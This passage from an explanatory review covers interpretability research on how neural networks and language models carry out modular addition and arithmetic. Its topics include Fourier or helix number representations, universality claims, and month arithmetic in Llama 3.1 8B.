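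The opposing view is that a loose enough template will fit any network that solves the task. McCracken and colleagues are open to this objection because they describe the aCRT as a shared solution at Marr's computational level, which covers only what problem a system solves. All networks with perfect accuracy match at that level automatically.

One way to judge whether a template is too loose is to look for methods that solve the task but do not fit it. For modular addition, a network could memorise the table, with one neuron for each entry. It could also store the numbers along a line, add them, and subtract n if the sum is n or more. The aCRT excludes both methods because neither uses just a few waves.

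However, the idea of an approximate coset adds little to this. In the schoolbook method, a neuron might fire whenever a + b is at least 12. If b is 5, it fires when a is 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11. This unbroken run of numbers counts as an approximate coset with step size 1, so neurons in the schoolbook method also fire on approximate cosets. The stronger requirement is that the neurons' responses are waves, with only a few frequencies in the whole network.

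The geometric version of universality has a similar weakness. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that their results make the universality hypothesis tenable again, and ask whether networks always learn either one universal shape, which would be the torus for modular addition, or a linear projection of it. But if a network stores a and b on circles and only forms weighted sums of their coordinates before the ReLU, its first layer can produce only linear projections of the torus, including a useless one that ignores b. For networks without attention, the claim therefore follows from the circular embeddings. It is more informative for transformers with ordinary attention, which could multiply the inputs first but mostly do so only weakly.

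Weak universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it, names no particular principle, so no observation can count against it until someone specifies one. The more specific claims are easier to test:

| Claim | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strong universality | Similarly trained networks use features that no relabelling can exchange | Found on S₅ |
| All networks compose group elements by multiplying irrep matrices | A network that finds the product in another way | Permutation networks compare coset memberships, although one can still write their combined output as a matrix product |
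| Modular-addition networks with a trained embedding or extra depth follow the aCRT | Accuracy collapses when fitted waves replace the neurons, or the number of frequencies grows in proportion to n | Neither, in most of the settings tested |
| First layers in modular addition are projections of one torus | The network needs first-layer neurons that respond to waves in a + b | A few such neurons in transformers, which can usually do without these waves |
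| Networks use cosets or approximate cosets in every group | Neurons that follow neither cosets nor closeness on a Cayley graph chosen in advance | Support from dihedral and a few other groups; most groups untested |

In the last row, the graph must be chosen in advance. If researchers could choose it after seeing the neurons, they could make every neuron fit, because for any set of group elements, some Cayley graph makes them all neighbours of a given element.

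### Addition in language models

The small networks learn one operation from a table of arbitrary symbols. Language models learn about numbers from text, where numbers also appear as dates, prices and page numbers, and they are not given a complete addition table. The two kinds of training may not lead to the same solution.

By 2024, researchers had proposed two different accounts of arithmetic in language models. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition relied on waves in its representations of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which particular neurons apply simple rules, rather than with a single algorithm.

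Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued in more detail that language models use waves to add. They tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

They described each number a with nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it depends only on the last digit. The cosine and sine for one period trace a circle, and plotting that circle against a gives a helix. They call the whole structure a helix for this reason.

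To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's actual state for the right number raised it by 8.34, while inserting a nine-term polynomial fit raised it by only 3.09. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than nine principal components. GPT-J's representations of numbers therefore seem to have additional structure that matters less for addition.

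Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into the answer. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. The helix for a + b is good evidence that the model adds angles, but the pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b. Telling the two algorithms apart requires knowing how the model combines its inputs, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The helix for a + b also accounted for less of the effect in Llama than in the other two models.

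Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes the addition circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku as learned heuristics that work like lookup tables. For instance, one feature activates when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum.

This description overlaps with the clock description. The numbers that end in 6 are a coset of the multiples of 10, so the lookup entry performs one step of addition mod 10. The two would differ at neighbouring digits. A pure wave with period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 6 reaches 81 per cent of its maximum at numbers ending in 5 or 7, whereas a strict lookup entry would not respond to them. Many entries together could still produce the same logits as a group of waves, so researchers can agree about a model's output but disagree about what its neurons do.

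### Similar spectra, different uses

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how numbers are stored in many different models by measuring how strongly their embeddings varied with each period. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in models with other architectures such as Mamba, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same peaks appeared without any model, in counts of how often each number occurs in text.

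At the most specific level in the table, language models agree with each other more than the small networks do, probably because their symbols, unlike those in addition mod 113, are not interchangeable. How often each number appears in text already favours periods 2, 5 and 10, and every model learns from much the same text.

But a model can have a peak without being able to use the information. Fu and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 96 for remainders after division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than chance.

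They prove that a peak is necessary for recovering the remainder but not sufficient. To see why, split each number below 100 into its last digit r and its tens digit m, and store it as the single value

$$e = A\,r + B\,m$$

If A is 1 and B is 0, all numbers that end in 7 are at the same point, and a classifier can recognise them. If A and B are both 1, each number is stored as the sum of its digits, so 17, 26 and 35 all become 8. The signal at period 10 and its harmonics is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on A, but the last digit can't be recovered in the second case.

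The training data had a similar effect in practice. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random from the same distribution, the transformer kept its Fourier peaks but its classifier scores fell to chance. They warn that earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. The criticism applies only partly to Nanda's group, who also removed individual frequencies and measured how much performance fell.

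Fu and colleagues then trained transformers on addition alone, with two seeds for each of two optimisers. The result depended on how the model divides numbers into tokens. With numbers of up to nine digits, cut into blocks of three, all the models learned the periods 2, 5 and 10. Each block of the answer is a sum mod 1,000, possibly with a carry, so the model has to solve a modular problem for each block. With numbers up to 999, each stored as one token, the model doesn't have to solve a modular problem. In that setting, the learned frequencies varied with the seed and the optimiser, and one of the runs never generalised.

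The number base also affected the results. Training in base 15 produced clear remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced peaks at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues link this difference to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits addition mod 15 into addition mod 3 and mod 5 but cannot split addition mod 16, because 16 is a power of a single prime.

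### Adding months without a twelve-month clock

Questions about cycles, such as which month comes six months after August, are the most natural place to look for modular addition in a language model. Researchers had already found that language models store the months on a circle, so a model could in principle answer by moving six twelfths of the way around it from August.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 into February. They found the circle of months where the model reads the word "August", but could not reliably find one at the position and layer where the model adds.

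They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state between prompts. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model produced 14. Months questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both mean March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum mod 12. Even for months questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

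The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the model uses the same groups for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study from the company where several of the researchers work, works through 6 + 8 this way. The sum is 0 mod 2, 4 mod 5 and 4 mod 10. Those remainders also fit 24, 34 and so on, so the model needs the longer periods to settle on 14. Because 14 and 114 have the same remainders for all six periods, the account fits another observation by Feucht and colleagues, that copying the state from a question about months sometimes made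 the model answer an addition prompt with 114.

Llama therefore only partly matches the small networks. It finds the sum by combining several circles, much as the aCRT describes, but for the months it adds first and then reduces mod 12, which the aCRT excludes. Someone who expected Llama to use a twelve-month clock because small networks learn clocks would have been wrong, even though the circle of months would have seemed to support that prediction.

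The neurons also differ. In Llama, each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from its input, so it doesn't have to approximate a product with ReLUs. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, the two numbers entered through separate factors in about 17 of the 28 neurons. This difference comes from the architecture, and studying more ReLU networks would not have revealed it.

To change Llama's answers by moving its state around the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, so other parts of the model probably contribute to the answers. They did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February.

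### A known circuit inside a larger task

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested an intermediate case, in which modular addition is one part of a longer task. Their two-layer transformer reads assignments such as c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by a sum such as b + 19, and must give the answer mod 59. They withheld about 30 per cent of possible number pairs from training, in every form, and kept certain variables out of certain positions.

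The network was 99.4 per cent accurate on the missing sums and 99.6 per cent accurate on variables in new positions. Attention finds the numbers assigned to the variables and passes them to the final layer of neurons, which adds them. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this last part and gave it pairs of numbers directly, it was correct on 99.94 per cent of all pairs. The same neurons therefore do the addition whether the numbers are given directly or through variables.

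The circuit looks like the one in the smaller networks. Exoo and colleagues compared a neuron's pre-activation with the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b and found a near-perfect match. However, they show this match for only one neuron, and their detailed analysis covers one training run. A second run had a similar learning curve but had trouble with a different variable in a different position.

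The result supports the idea that a circuit can persist within a larger system when the conditions that produced it remain. The numbers are still arbitrary symbols, the modulus is still fixed, and sums without variables train the network directly on modular addition. The network learned those sums before it could use variables. Llama had no comparable training on addition mod 12, and Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do explicit arithmetic mod 7, 12 or 24.

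### What an interpreter can assume about another model

If two networks have the same architecture, task and way of encoding the inputs, an interpreter who understands one can reasonably start analyzing the other with the same tools. For modular addition, that means looking for waves in the first layer, grouping the neurons by frequency and checking whether fitted waves can replace them. For a permutation group, it means looking for neurons that concentrate on one irrep and are nearly constant on cosets. These expectations have held for most networks researchers have examined.

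The interpreter cannot assume that the second network has the same frequencies or irreps, the same number of them, or neurons in the same places. The second network may also lack a complete circuit, since nearly half of Wu and colleagues' S₅ networks did not fit the ρ-set account. An intervention designed for the first network, such as deleting one frequency, might have no effect on the second.

An explanation of one model is only a hypothesis about another with a different architecture or training data. Tokenization alone can change the problem. GPT-J represents each number up to 361 as a single token, but Gemma 2 9B tokenizes each digit separately and, as Kantamneni and Tegmark note, needs some further method to combine the digits. To show that both models add in the same way, researchers would have to change the circles in each and check whether the answers change as predicted, because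 finding the same circles in both would not be enough.

The evidence is much broader for how language models store numbers than for how they add them. Fu and colleagues recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The detailed studies of the role of waves in addition cover three models with at most eight billion parameters, and Feucht and colleagues do not assume that the mechanism they found in Llama 3.1 8B exists in other models.
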